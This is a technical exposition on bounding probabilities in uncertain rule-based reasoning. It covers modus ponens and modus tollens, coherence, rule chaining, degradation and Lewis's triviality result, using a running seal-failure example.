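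Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives a short argument that the uncertainty of a valid inference's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. A conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as that premise, and several premises can be joined into one with "and". So it is enough to show that the uncertainty of "X and Y" is at most the sum of the uncertainties of X and Y. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, placed lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1 must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of X and Y, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The uncertainty of "X and Y" is then at most 0.3, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2. The argument extends to three or more premises by adding them one at a time.

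The forward example uses the same numbers, and 0.7 is also the lower bound under the material reading. The theorem's bound cannot be improved in general, because if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some probabilities make the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

The proof treats each premise as a statement that is true or false. A rule read as a conditional probability is not obviously such a statement, and David Lewis showed that P(B|A) cannot in general be the probability of any statement. Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, had already suggested re-examining the apparent equivalence of "not p, or q" and "if p then q". We can still take 1 − c as the rule's uncertainty and check whether the limit holds.

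For modus ponens, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most 1 − ac, which is 0.28 in the example, while the premises' uncertainties sum to 0.3. For modus tollens, it is at most (1 − n)/c, which is 0.333, while the sum is 0.4. The modus tollens limit is never more than the sum when c + n is at least 1, and when c + n is below 1 the sum exceeds 1 and imposes no limit. So in both patterns the conclusion's uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Contraposition fails this test, because in the repair bench example a rule with uncertainty 0.1 has a contrapositive with uncertainty 0.5. Adams and Levine noticed that with conditionals the limit can be a product of probabilities instead of a sum of uncertainties, as in modus ponens, which allows less doubt in the conclusion.

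### Antecedents with probability zero

Textbooks usually define P(B|A) as P(A and B)/P(A), which is undefined when P(A) = 0. This is a problem for knowledge bases, because a designer may know what would happen if a seal failed while being certain that it has not. Some authors have set P(B|A) to 1 in such cases, but then P(not-B|A) is also 1, and the two probabilities sum to 2 instead of 1.

Bruno de Finetti avoided the problem by treating probabilities as prices. Someone whose probability for a pressure drop is 0.6 regards 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the pressure drops, and will buy or sell at that price. If the seal has failed, a ticket for "B given A" pays 1 if the pressure drops and nothing if it stays steady. If the seal is sound, the buyer gets the price back. Prices are coherent if no combination of trades at those prices guarantees a loss.

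The bounds for modus ponens are the limits of coherent pricing. Suppose a mechanic sets the price of A at 0.8, of "B given A" at 0.9 and of B at 0.6, which is below the lower bound of 0.72. Somebody can then persuade the mechanic to buy a ticket for "B given A", buy nine tenths of a ticket for A and sell a ticket for B. The mechanic gains or loses as follows:

| Case | "B given A", bought for 0.90 | 0.9 of A, bought for 0.72 | B, sold for 0.60 | Total |
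|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed seal, pressure drops | +0.10 | +0.18 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Failed seal, pressure steady | −0.90 | +0.18 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Sound seal, pressure drops | 0 | −0.72 | −0.40 | −1.12 |
| Sound seal, pressure steady | 0 | −0.72 | +0.60 | −0.12 |

The mechanic loses at least 0.12, the difference between 0.72 and 0.6, whatever happens. De Finetti's Fundamental Theorem, which Wallmann and Kleiter quote, shows that the coherent values for a further event always form a single closed interval, sometimes just one point, so every value between the two bounds is coherent.

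A price for "B given A" makes sense even if P(A) = 0, because it does not involve a division. To check coherence, one first tries to assign the individual cases probabilities that fit the premises. If a conditioning event gets probability 0, one then solves a second set of equations that covers only the cases in which such events occur. In the second set, the seal rule can have strength 0.9 and "if A then not-B" strength 0.1, even though failure has probability 0 in the first.

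This accounts for a small difference between published versions of modus tollens. Under the ratio definition, P(not-A) can come arbitrarily close to its upper bound of 1 but cannot reach it, because P(B|A) would then be undefined, whereas under de Finetti's approach it can equal 1. This also explains why contraposition counts as uninformative even for a rule of strength 1. The contrapositive must also have strength 1 if P(not-B) is positive, but it can have any strength if P(not-B) is 0.

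### Asking the expert for a second number

The interval for modus ponens exists only because P(B|not-A) is unknown. PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration from the 1970s, required its experts to supply this probability along with P(B|A). If the pressure drops in 20% of the cases with a sound seal, the running example gives

P(B) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The backward calculation also gives a single value. P(B) is 0.3 and must equal 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a), so a = 0.1/0.7 and P(not-A) is 0.857. Specifying P(B|not-A) can also reveal an inconsistency, because P(B) is a weighted average of P(B|A) and P(B|not-A) and must lie between them. If the expert said that sound seals lose pressure 40% of the time, no value of a would make P(B) equal 0.3.

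Eick objects that experts may know P(B|A) exactly and have little idea of P(B|not-A). P(wet street|rain) is 1, for example, but P(wet street|no rain) is hard to estimate. Eick therefore asks only for P(B|A), given as a range from c₁ to c₂, and fills in the missing number by assumption. If P(A) is x, the formula computes

lowest P(B) = c₁x + (1 − c₂)(1 − x)

highest P(B) = c₂x + (1 − c₁)(1 − x)

If P(A) is itself a range, the formula takes the smaller value at the two ends for the lower bound and the larger value for the upper. Eick describes the assumption as setting P(B|not-A) equal to P(B|A), but the formula uses 1 − c₂ and 1 − c₁ in the place of P(B|not-A). It therefore assumes that P(not-B|not-A) equals P(B|A), or in other words that "if not-A then not-B" is as strong as the original rule. For a seal rule of exactly 0.9 the results are:

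| P(A) | Eick's formula | Bounds from the premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 0.56 | 0.548 | 0.504 to 0.944 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| anything from 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |

The third row is a case of denying the antecedent. When the seal is sound, the formula gives a probability of 0.9 that the pressure is steady. For the rain rule, which has strength 1, it would give a probability of 1 that the street is not wet in dry weather. Eick prevents such results with a threshold. With the suggested settings, a rule applies only if the midpoint of the range for P(A) is above 0.55 and the range is narrower than 0.85. This excludes the last two rows, but the assumption still affects rows that pass the threshold. In the second row, it reduces an interval 0.44 wide to a single number.

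Eick acknowledges an error that grows as P(A) falls. When experts do know something about the cases without A, Eick lets them write a separate rule for not-A. A simpler correction is to let P(B|not-A) range from 0 to 1, which gives the bounds in the last column and needs no threshold. Contrary to Eick's claim, MYCIN's multiplication is not a special case of the formula. Eick translates a certainty factor of 0.5 into the range 0.75 to 1. When both rule and fact have this range, the lower bound is 0.5625, which translates back into a factor of 0.125, whereas MYCIN gives 0.25.

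### When the evidence is new

The bounds hold for probabilities that describe a single state of knowledge. To combine a rule's strength, taken from past cases, with new evidence about one machine, we must know which of the old probabilities the evidence leaves unchanged.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey studied this question. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, states two conditions for updating by ordinary conditioning on a proposition. You must now fully believe it, and its relevance to every other proposition must be the same as before. Jeffrey's rule keeps only the second condition. If new evidence changes P(A) to a′ but leaves P(B|A) and P(B|not-A) alone, then

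new P(B) = a′ × P(B|A) + (1 − a′) × P(B|not-A)

This is the same sum that gave 0.76, except that a′ = 0.8 now comes from an inspection. If P(B|not-A) is unknown, the bounds 0.72 and 0.92 apply again. Nilsson's treatment of new evidence on the material reading makes the same assumption, as does Eick's derivation. The assumption is reasonable if the inspector looked at the seal, but not if the inspector inferred the failure from a falling gauge, since a falling gauge is evidence about the pressure whatever the state of the seal.

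For modus tollens, the new evidence concerns B, and the assumption holds the wrong quantities fixed. A gauge reading is evidence about the seal only through the pressure, so P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) stay the same and P(B|A) changes. Suppose a good gauge shows that a machine on the repair bench has steady pressure. From the table, the probability of a sound seal rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But putting the old strength of 0.9 into the modus tollens formula with n = 1 gives P(not-A) = 1, as does any strength above 0. The formula is correct, but the rule's strength for this machine is no longer 0.9. Now that we know the pressure is steady, the probability that it has dropped is 0, whether or not the seal has failed.

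The same happens with weaker evidence. If the gauge is doubtful and steady pressure gets a probability of 0.7, Jeffrey's rule gives

new P(not-A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/820 = 0.354

This is far below the "lower bound" of 0.667 in the running example. The rule's strength for this machine has fallen to about 0.46. With that value, the formula gives a bound of 0.35.

This explains an apparent contradiction between Wagner's bound and Elliott Sober's *Intelligent design and probability reasoning* (2002), which argues that modus ponens has a probabilistic analogue but modus tollens does not. Sober points out that we may observe something a hypothesis makes very improbable without the hypothesis becoming improbable. He is criticizing the argument that evolutionary theory must be false if it makes complex adaptations very unlikely. Wagner's bound does not support that argument, because the bound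 concerns probabilities that all hold at the same time. If a theory makes an observation improbable but the observation was to be expected anyway, the theory must already have been improbable. How making the observation changes the theory's probability depends on how probable the theory was before and how well its rivals predict the observation.

Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, describes a related failure that involves no new evidence. An urn holds 40 big marbles, 30 of them red, and 60 small ones, 10 of them red. If a marble drawn from it is big, it is likely to be red. The marble is not likely to be red, since only 40 of the 100 are, but it does not follow that the marble is not big. With c = 0.75 and n = 0.6, the conditional reading supports only the weaker conclusion that the marble is small with a probability of at least 0.467, and the actual probability is 0.6.

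The range of 0.667 to 1 in the running example is therefore correct if the 0.9 and the 0.7 belong to the same state of knowledge. For instance, a mechanic may expect steady pressure because somebody has just serviced the machine, and still think that a failed seal would make the pressure drop with probability 0.9. But if the 0.7 comes from a gauge and the 0.9 from earlier cases, these two numbers alone do not restrict P(not-A). It could be anywhere from close to 0, if nearly all such seals had failed, to close to 1, if hardly any had. To reason backwards from the gauge, the mechanic also needs to know how often seals fail and how often the pressure drops when they are sound.

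## How much certainty is lost over many premises and chains of rules?

The bounds so far come from one rule and one fact. In a knowledge base, the conclusion of one rule is often the antecedent of the next, and many rules have several antecedents. Each added premise can be wrong, so the conclusion usually becomes less certain. The size of the loss depends on how we interpret the rules and on the direction of the inference.

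### Chains of rules

Suppose that a failed seal (A) makes the pressure drop (B₁), a pressure drop makes the pump overheat (B₂), an overheated pump trips a switch (B₃), and so on through k rules. We can apply the one-rule bounds repeatedly, feeding the lowest probability of each conclusion into the next rule. On the material reading, with a for P(A) and m₁ to mₖ for the strengths, this gives

a − (1 − m₁) − … − (1 − mₖ) ≤ P(Bₖ) ≤ mₖ

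The lower bound falls by 1 − m at each rule until it reaches 0, and the upper bound depends only on the last rule. On the conditional reading, with strengths c₁ to cₖ, each rule multiplies the lower bound:

a × c₁ × … × cₖ ≤ P(Bₖ) ≤ 1 − a × c₁ × … × cₖ₋₁ × (1 − cₖ)

The upper bound follows from the one-rule formula, which we can rewrite as 1 − P(antecedent) × (1 − c). This is highest when the last rule's antecedent, Bₖ₋₁, is as improbable as possible, and the lowest probability Bₖ₋₁ can have is a × c₁ × … × cₖ₋₁.

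Jahn and Scheutz give a different upper bound, in which the product also includes cₖ. With only one rule, their formula gives 0.928 for the running example instead of 0.92, so the bound is valid but looser than necessary. Their more general theorem leaves cₖ out, but when the strengths are ranges, it uses the high ends of the earlier rules' ranges where it should use the low ends, so its interval can be too narrow.

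If P(A) is 0.8 and every rule has strength 0.9, the bounds are:

| Rules | Material reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.648 to 0.928 |
| 4 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.525 to 0.942 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.344 to 0.962 |

As with one rule, the conditional lower bound is higher because the doubt about a rule applies only to cases in which its antecedent holds. In a chain, these cases may become fewer at each step. After seven rules they may be only 0.383 of the total, so the eighth rule lowers the bound by 0.038. But a rule that fails in only 0.038 of all cases has a material strength of 0.962, so the two columns start from different information. To keep the lower bound at 0.5 after eight rules, the strengths must be at least 0.9625 on the material reading and about 0.943 on the conditional one.

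These bounds apply to P(Bₖ) over all cases. The rules alone place no limit on P(Bₖ|A), as chained defaults about penguins and birds show.

Chains also weaken modus tollens. On the material reading, P(not-A) is at least P(not-Bₖ) minus the sum of the rules' doubts. On the conditional reading, each antecedent is at most 1/c times as probable as its consequent, so

P(not-A) ≥ 1 − [1 − P(not-Bₖ)] / (c₁ × … × cₖ)

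If P(not-Bₖ) is 0.7 and every rule has strength 0.9, the material bound falls from 0.6 for one rule to 0 for seven. The conditional bound falls from 0.667 for one rule to 0.303 for eight, and reaches 0 at twelve rules. With modus ponens, the conditional bound approaches 0 but never reaches it.

### Several antecedents in one rule

For a rule with k antecedents, we first need to know how often they all hold together. If their probabilities are a₁ to aₖ, all of them hold with a probability of at least

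s = 1 − (1 − a₁) − … − (1 − aₖ), or 0 if this is negative

A theorem that Wallmann and Kleiter derive from work by Angelo Gilio then gives

cs ≤ P(B) ≤ cs + 1 − s

This is the one-rule formula with s in place of P(A). In their example, three antecedents have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the rule has strength 0.8. Suppose the antecedents are that the seal has failed, the main pump is running and the valve is closed. Then s is 0.65, and the probability of a pressure drop lies between 0.52 and 0.87. If we add a fourth antecedent with probability 0.8, that a backup pump is running, and the pressure drops with probability only 0.1 when all four hold, then s is 0.45 and the interval is 0.045 to 0.595.

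The interval has moved down, as it should, but its width has grown from 0.35 to 0.55. Wallmann and Kleiter (2014), in *Probability Propagation in Generalized Inference Forms*, credit Gilio with showing that such inferences "degrade", meaning that more premises lead to wider intervals. If the strength had stayed at 0.8, the new interval would be 0.36 to 0.91, which contains the old one. They call this strong degradation. In weak degradation, the interval widens but can also move. In both cases, enough uncertain antecedents make the interval 0 to 1. Ten antecedents with probability 0.9 each are enough, or five with probability 0.8 each, even if the rule has strength 1.

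The interval widens because a rule with more antecedents covers fewer cases and gives no information about the others. In the example we also had to give up the three-antecedent rule, because it is inconsistent with the new rule and these probabilities. All four antecedents hold in at least 0.45 of cases, and the pressure stays steady in 90% of those, which is at least 0.405 of all cases. Under the old rule, the first three antecedents hold and the pressure stays steady in at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all cases.

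When the two rules are compatible, keeping both never widens the interval. Suppose P(A₁) is 0.7, P(A₂) is 0.8, and both "if A₁ then B" and "if A₁ and A₂ then B" have strength 0.8. The shorter rule puts P(B) between 0.56 and 0.86, the longer one between 0.4 and 0.9, and the two together between 0.56 and 0.86. The longer rule doesn't help because it covers only cases that the shorter rule already covers. The remaining uncertainty comes from cases without A₁, and only information about those can reduce it. Wallmann and Kleiter nevertheless find it paradoxical that the more specific rule is irrelevant, and conclude that probability logic is too weak for practical decisions.

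Bayes' theorem uses such information because it includes the probability of each sign when the hypothesis is false. In another of their examples, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.1, and after two signs its probability is between 0.07 and 0.09. A third sign occurs with probability 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.001 if it is false. Adding this sign raises the probability of the hypothesis to between 0.917 and 0.982.

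Their generalised modus tollens also escapes the collapse to 0 to 1, but it concerns a rule with several consequents, "if A then B₁ and … and Bₖ". One false consequent is enough to count against A, so the bound depends on the consequent most likely to be false. If that one is false with probability n, and c + n is more than 1, then

P(not-A) ≥ 1 − (1 − n)/c

Suppose a failed seal (A) makes the pressure drop, the fluid leak and a warning light come on, all together with probability 0.9. If the pressure is steady with probability 0.7 and each of the other two signs is less likely to be absent, P(not-A) is at least 0.667, the same bound as with pressure alone. Adding consequents cannot lower n, the highest probability that any one of them is absent, but it can lower c, the probability that they all occur given A. If c falls to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.6.

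Modus tollens gives a weaker conclusion about each antecedent when a rule has several. If "if A₁, A₂ and A₃ then B" has strength 0.8 and P(not-B) is 0.7, the probability that at least one antecedent is false is at least 0.625, but we don't learn which one. To get a lower bound on P(not-A₁), we subtract the probabilities that A₂ and A₃ are false. If P(A₂) is 0.8 and P(A₃) is 0.95, P(not-A₁) is at least 0.625 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.375, and each additional uncertain antecedent would lower this bound further.

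### Independence and maximum entropy

One remedy is to assume that the antecedents are independent and multiply their probabilities. In the example with three antecedents, all of them then hold with probability 0.684 instead of at least 0.65, and the interval for B narrows slightly, from 0.52–0.87 to 0.547–0.863. The gain is larger for ten antecedents with probability 0.9 each, which together hold with probability 0.349 instead of at least 0. Wallmann and Kleiter consider independence a strong and often unjustified assumption. They also report that exchangeability, the weaker assumption that the order of the events makes no difference, does not prevent degradation.

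Assuming independence can also lead to large errors. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small diagnostic program for a patient with chest pain. An abnormal heart tracing has probability 0.03, and a high level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, has probability 0.02. But if troponin is high, the tracing is abnormal with probability 0.9. Treating the facts as independent gives a probability of heart disease of 0.07%, whereas the program's figures imply 1.5% to 2.1%.

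The usual independence assumption for a chain is that once we know whether the pressure has dropped, learning the state of the seal doesn't change the probabilities for the pump. This assumption doesn't narrow the bounds on P(Bₖ), because the distributions that produce the two extremes already satisfy it. But it does guarantee that the chained rule "if A then Bₖ" has a strength of at least c₁ × … × cₖ, which is 0.43 for eight rules of strength 0.9.

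Narrowing the bounds on P(Bₖ) requires a second number for each rule, the probability of its consequent when its antecedent is false. If this is 0.2 for every rule, each step turns a probability p into 0.2 + 0.7p. Eight rules then turn 0.8 into 0.674, 0 into 0.628 and 1 into 0.686, so the result is precise but hardly depends on the starting probability for the seal.

If experts can give only ranges for a rule's two probabilities, the interval for the conclusion still does not have to widen to 0 to 1. Suppose the conclusion has probability 0.85 to 0.95 when the antecedent holds and 0.15 to 0.25 when it does not. Starting from 0.8, eight such rules give 0.517 to 0.831, and no chain of them gives an interval wider than 1/3. Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, tested a fast method that converts such ranges into belief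 functions on randomly generated chains. In long chains, its intervals were about 40% wider than the exact ones for two-valued variables and twice as wide for five-valued variables. For true-or-false statements, the exact calculation is as simple as the one above, so there is little reason to accept the extra width.

Maximum entropy, which Nilsson used with the material reading, fills in all the missing numbers at once. In the seal example with the conditional reading, it again sets the probability of a pressure drop to 0.5 when the seal is sound, so P(B) = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

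Its assumptions can be surprising. If we have no evidence about the alarm, adding the rule "if the pressure drops, an alarm sounds" with strength 0.9 lowers the probability of a pressure drop from 0.82 to 0.80. When the pressure is steady, no rule constrains the alarm, so the method gives it an even chance of sounding, which has more entropy than a chance of 0.9. The method therefore shifts some probability towards steady pressure, although the new rule gives no reason to.

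Maximum entropy can also introduce independence assumptions. *Deep probabilistic logic programming for diagnostic reasoning from incomplete information* (2026) uses it to complete partial medical knowledge for detecting strokes. If we know only the probability of each symptom given an illness, the resulting distribution makes the symptoms independent given the illness. This assumption is wrong if, for instance, one symptom causes another.

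### Stopping early

The remaining remedy adds no assumption about the probabilities and only reduces the work of finding the bounds. *Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (Frisch and Haddawy, 1992) describes a procedure that starts with the interval 0 to 1 and searches for proofs. Each proof gives an interval for the conclusion, and the procedure keeps the overlap of all the intervals found so far. A user who stops it early gets an interval that may be too wide but always contains the narrowest one the premises justify.

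One example combines modus ponens and modus tollens. Suppose that a cracked seal has certainly failed and that a failed seal certainly makes the pressure drop. If the seal has cracked with probability 0.2, then by modus ponens the probability of failure is at least 0.2. If the pressure has dropped with probability 0.6, then by modus tollens the probability of failure is at most 0.6. The probability of failure therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and no method can narrow this range without more information.

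The proofs also explain the answer, which a linear programme does not. But Frisch and Haddawy prove that their rules always reach the best bounds only for simple problems, in which every rule is certain and links two basic statements. In other problems the procedure may stop improving the bounds before reaching the best ones. *Correctness of Anytime Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (1997) points out that the procedure also relies on consistent premises but has no systematic way of checking them. The paper proposes checking consistency by linear programming first, then using anytime deduction to justify the bounds.

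Praline, a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues, improves on this. It extends Datalog, a rule language for databases, and lets users state whatever they know about correlations between facts. It first finds loose but valid bounds, then tightens them until they are within a chosen distance of the best ones. In one example, it narrows 0.288–0.467 to 0.338–0.417; the best bounds are 0.34–0.42.

The team tested Praline on 30 problems, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a limit of three hours each. Exact optimisation finished 12, and on those Praline's bounds were off by less than 0.002 on average. Praline finished all 30, the slowest in about 24 minutes. It gives up its guarantee to handle very large groups of correlated facts, but the guarantee still covered at least 73% of the roughly 97,000 conclusions.

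Praline allows correlated facts but assumes that the rules are independent. Like other Datalog systems, it also treats a statement that no rule derives as false, so it assumes that only a failed seal can start the chain of eight rules. It would therefore return exactly 0.344 for that chain, the lower bound on the conditional reading.

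## Can a rule with a conditional probability be treated as a statement?

The calculations so far use each rule as a condition that the probabilities must satisfy. Some knowledge bases also need to use a rule as if it were an ordinary statement. An engineer may want to put one rule inside another, as in "if seals fail when the pump overheats, the factory recalls the batch". A colleague may want to deny a rule, or an inspector may report one as a finding that is itself only 80% certain.

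Under the material reading, a rule can be treated as a statement because it means "not A, or B". This is not obviously possible under the conditional reading. P(B|A) is a ratio of two probabilities, and it is unclear what the probability of "if A then B, and C" should be. The neatest solution would be a statement A → B that is true in some cases, false in others, and always has the probability P(B|A). Robert Stalnaker offered a candidate in which A → B is true in a given case if B holds in the most similar case in which A holds. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) lists the formal conditions for a "Stalnaker conditional", including that a case in which A holds must count as its own most similar case.

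### Lewis's triviality result

In 1976 David Lewis proved that no statement, Stalnaker's included, can always have the probability P(B|A). The proof needs four assumptions:

1. A → B is either true or false in every case, so the ordinary laws of probability apply to it.
2. A → B is the same statement whatever probabilities a person has.
3. Someone who learns B can adopt the probabilities conditional on B, and someone who learns not-B can adopt those conditional on not-B. The results are again possible states of belief.
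4. In every possible state of belief where P(A) is positive, the probability of A → B equals P(B|A).

Suppose that "A and B" and "A and not-B" both have positive probability. By assumption 1, the law of total probability gives

P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | not-B) × P(not-B)

Now consider someone who has learned B. By assumptions 2 to 4, this person's probability for A → B is P(B | A and B), which is 1. For someone who has learned not-B it is P(B | A and not-B), which is 0. Substituting these values gives

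P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not-B) = P(B)

By assumption 4 the left side is P(B|A), so P(B|A) = P(B), and A doesn't change the probability of B. In the four-case table from the first section, P(B|A) is 0.8 and P(B) is 0.6, so the assumptions imply that 0.8 equals 0.6. The proof also forces A → B to be true in practically every case where the pressure drops and false in the rest, so the rule would mean no more than "the pressure drops".

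Critics attacked the third assumption, arguing that the negation of a piece of evidence is usually too vague to be anybody's evidence, so perhaps nobody ever learns exactly not-B. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, accepted the point and repeated the proof for a finite list of detailed, mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, including B. The other items exclude B, so their terms are 0 and the result is the same.

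Anthony Appiah raised a deeper objection, that a reasonable person never gives probability 0 to having misread the evidence, and so never conditions on the evidence completely. Lewis replied with a version of his argument for Jeffrey's rule. If evidence raises P(B) from 0.6 to 0.7 and then to 0.8, and the probabilities conditional on B and on not-B stay the same, the probability of any fixed statement changes in equal steps. But in the four-case table P(B|A) rises in unequal steps, from 0.800 to 0.862 to 0.914, so it is not the probability of a fixed statement.

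Most theorists therefore give up one of the other assumptions. Adams gave up the first, doubting that a rule with a false antecedent is true or false. Stalnaker (1975) and Bas van Fraassen gave up the second, and Lewis agreed that the proofs do not apply to their proposals. Lewis gave up the fourth. On his view, people assert a rule to the degree P(B|A), but not because that is the probability that the rule is true. In *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* (2019), Fitelson also rejects the fourth assumption in its full strength. He argues that a principle can be a rational requirement without holding in every state of belief used in Lewis's proofs.

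### A family between the two readings

Jahn and Scheutz replace the fourth assumption with their sliding scale, which runs from the conditional reading (γ = 0) to the material one (γ = 1) and gives a rule the strength

g = [P(A and B) + γ × P(not-A)] / [P(A) + γ × P(not-A)]

Solving for P(A and B) gives the bounds for modus ponens. With a for P(A), the lower bound is a weighted average of the bounds on the two readings:

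lowest P(B) = (1 − γ) × ag + γ × (a + g − 1)

highest P(B) = lowest P(B) + 1 − a

For modus tollens, with n for P(not-B), the lower bound on P(not-A) is the largest of 0 and two fractions:

(g + n − 1) / [g + γ(1 − g)] and (1 − g − n) / [(1 − γ)(1 − g)]

The upper bound is g / [g + γ(1 − g)]. When γ = 1, we omit the second fraction. Jahn and Scheutz have a sign error in their version of it, which makes the bound looser than necessary. The running example, with g = 0.9, gives:

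| γ | Forwards: P(B) | Backwards: P(not-A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 to 0.920 | 0.667 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 to 0.918 | 0.659 to 0.989 |
| 0.5 | 0.710 to 0.910 | 0.632 to 0.947 |
| 1 | 0.700 to 0.900 | 0.600 to 0.900 |

The forward interval has the same width for every γ. The backward one widens as γ falls, from 0.300 to 0.333.

The effect on the reversed rule, "if not-B then not-A", is much larger. Suppose that 72% of machines have a failed seal and a pressure drop, 8% have a failed seal and steady pressure, and 20% have a sound seal and an unknown pressure. At γ = 1 the reversed rule has strength 0.92, the same as the original. At γ = 0.5 its strength lies between 0.852 and 0.875, at γ = 0.1 between 0.535 and 0.773, and at γ = 0 between 0 and 0.714. Jahn and Scheutz conclude that a fairly small γ is enough to make modus tollens work well. But the extra precision comes from counting a share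 γ of all pressure drops as support for the reversed rule, even though a pressure drop is no evidence about what happens when the pressure is steady.

Jahn and Scheutz also give γ a concrete meaning. If a warning light comes on for every failed seal and, by mistake, for a share γ of the sound ones, then g is the probability that "not A, or B" is true of a machine whose light is on. In the 10,000 records, 100 seals failed and 50 of those failures were followed by a pressure drop. With γ = 0.1, the light comes on for 100 + 990 = 1,090 machines, and g = (50 + 990)/1,090 = 0.954. A mechanic who sees the light would rather know the probability of a pressure drop, which is 50/1,090, or 4.6%, if sound seals never lose pressure.

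When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, g is still a conditional probability, so the family does not turn the rule into a statement. The family avoids Lewis's proof by giving up the exact equality. Jahn and Scheutz propose a test for when the equality holds "within ε". They require γ × P(not-A) × P(A and not-B) to be at most ε. This test is too lenient for rare antecedents. In the 10,000 records, every γ passes with ε = 0.01. Even γ = 1 passes, although the strength is then 0.995 and P(B|A) is 0.5.

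### Rules as betting tickets

Angelo Gilio and Giuseppe Sanfilippo treat the rule "if A then B" as the payoff of de Finetti's ticket for "B given A". The ticket pays 1 if A and B are both true, 0 if A is true and B is false, and refunds its price, P(B|A), if A is false. The expected payoff is therefore P(B|A). The rule's negation is "if A then not-B", which has the value 0.2 in the four-case table. If the rule is read as a material conditional, its negation is "A and not-B", which has probability 0.1.

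Quantities of this kind can be combined. "The rule, and C" is worth the rule's value when C is true and 0 when C is false, so its expected value is

P(A and B and C) + P(B|A) × P(not-A and C)

Dividing this by P(C) gives the value of the iterated conditional "if C, then if A then B". In the four-case table, "the rule, and B" has the value 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56, and "the rule, and not-B" has the value 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. They add up to 0.8, as the law of total probability requires. Dividing by P(B) and P(not-B) gives 0.933 and 0.6, where Lewis's proof has 1 and 0. The results differ because the rule's value when the seal is sound is its present probability, which changes when someone learns about the pressure. This theory therefore gives up the second assumption, that the rule is the same statement for every set of probabilities.

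Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, use this approach for rules learned as facts. Let H be "the pump overheats", A "the seal fails" and C "the factory recalls the batch". The minor premise is the rule "if H then A", with value x, and the major premise is "if (if H then A), then C", with value y. Since C divides into a part that goes with the rule and a part that goes with its negation,

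P(C) = xy + (1 − x)t

where t is the value of C given the negated rule. The premises leave t free, so P(C) lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. (The paper's introduction has 1 − y in the upper bound, but its theorem has the correct 1 − x.) These are the bounds for an ordinary fact. If the report about overheating is worth 0.8 and the recall rule 0.9, the probability of a recall is between 0.72 and 0.92.

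A recent paper extends the approach backwards. Castronovo, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Probabilistic Weak Contraposition*, start from the fact that P(B|A) alone puts no limit on P(not-A|not-B). They add the premise that B is not certain, an idea that comes from default reasoning, where the premise is a negated rule: it is not the case that normally B. If P(B|A) = x, P(not-B) = y and x + y is more than 1, then

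P(not-A|not-B) ≥ (x + y − 1)/(xy)

and otherwise the lower bound is 0. In the running example the bound is 0.6/0.63 = 0.952. For the machines on the repair bench, where x is 0.9 and y is 0.18, it is 0.494, and the actual value is 0.5. If the rule is certain, any positive y makes the reversed rule certain too.

Castronovo and colleagues prove that the same formula holds when A and B are themselves rules. In their example, if a student named Lorenzo studies hard when he wants to pass, then normally he passes when he takes the exam. It is not the case that he normally passes when he takes it. So if he fails when he takes it, he normally does not study hard when he wants to pass.

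### A third truth value

Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, keep the rule's meaning fixed and give up the first assumption. "If A then B" is true when A and B are true, false when A is true and B false, and neither when A is false. They define the probability of any sentence as

P(it is true) / [P(it is true) + P(it is false)]

A simple rule "if A then B" has probability P(A and B)/P(A), which is P(B|A) by definition. A rule inside a rule needs a few more conventions. One, from William Cooper, is to treat an antecedent that is neither true nor false as if it were true. When one part of a sentence joined by "and" is neither true nor false, the sentence has the truth value of the other part.

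With these conventions, the law of total probability fails. In the four-case table, "the rule, and B" is true whenever B is true, which has probability 0.6. "The rule, and not-B" is true only when the seal is sound and the pressure steady, which has probability 0.3. These probabilities add up to 0.9, but the rule has probability 0.8, so the first step of Lewis's proof is invalid.

The two theories of compound rules give different results for a fair die. "If it lands even, it lands on 2" and "if it lands odd, it lands on 1" each have probability 1/3. On the three-valued theory, their conjunction is true if the die shows 1 or 2 and false otherwise, so its probability is also 1/3. On the betting theory, the conjunction is worth 1/3 if the die shows 1 or 2 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1/9. The value 1/3 seems right, since the two rules together specify the exact outcome whether the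 die lands even or odd.

But Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, points out a problem with the three-valued convention for "and". If we join the seal rule to a statement that is always true, such as "the seal has failed or it has not", the result is true whenever the seal is sound. Its probability is then that of the material implication, 0.9 instead of 0.8, although the added statement carries no information. We could instead require both parts to be true, but then "if the seal fails the pressure drops, and if it is sound the pressure stays steady" could never be true, because one of the two antecedents is always false.

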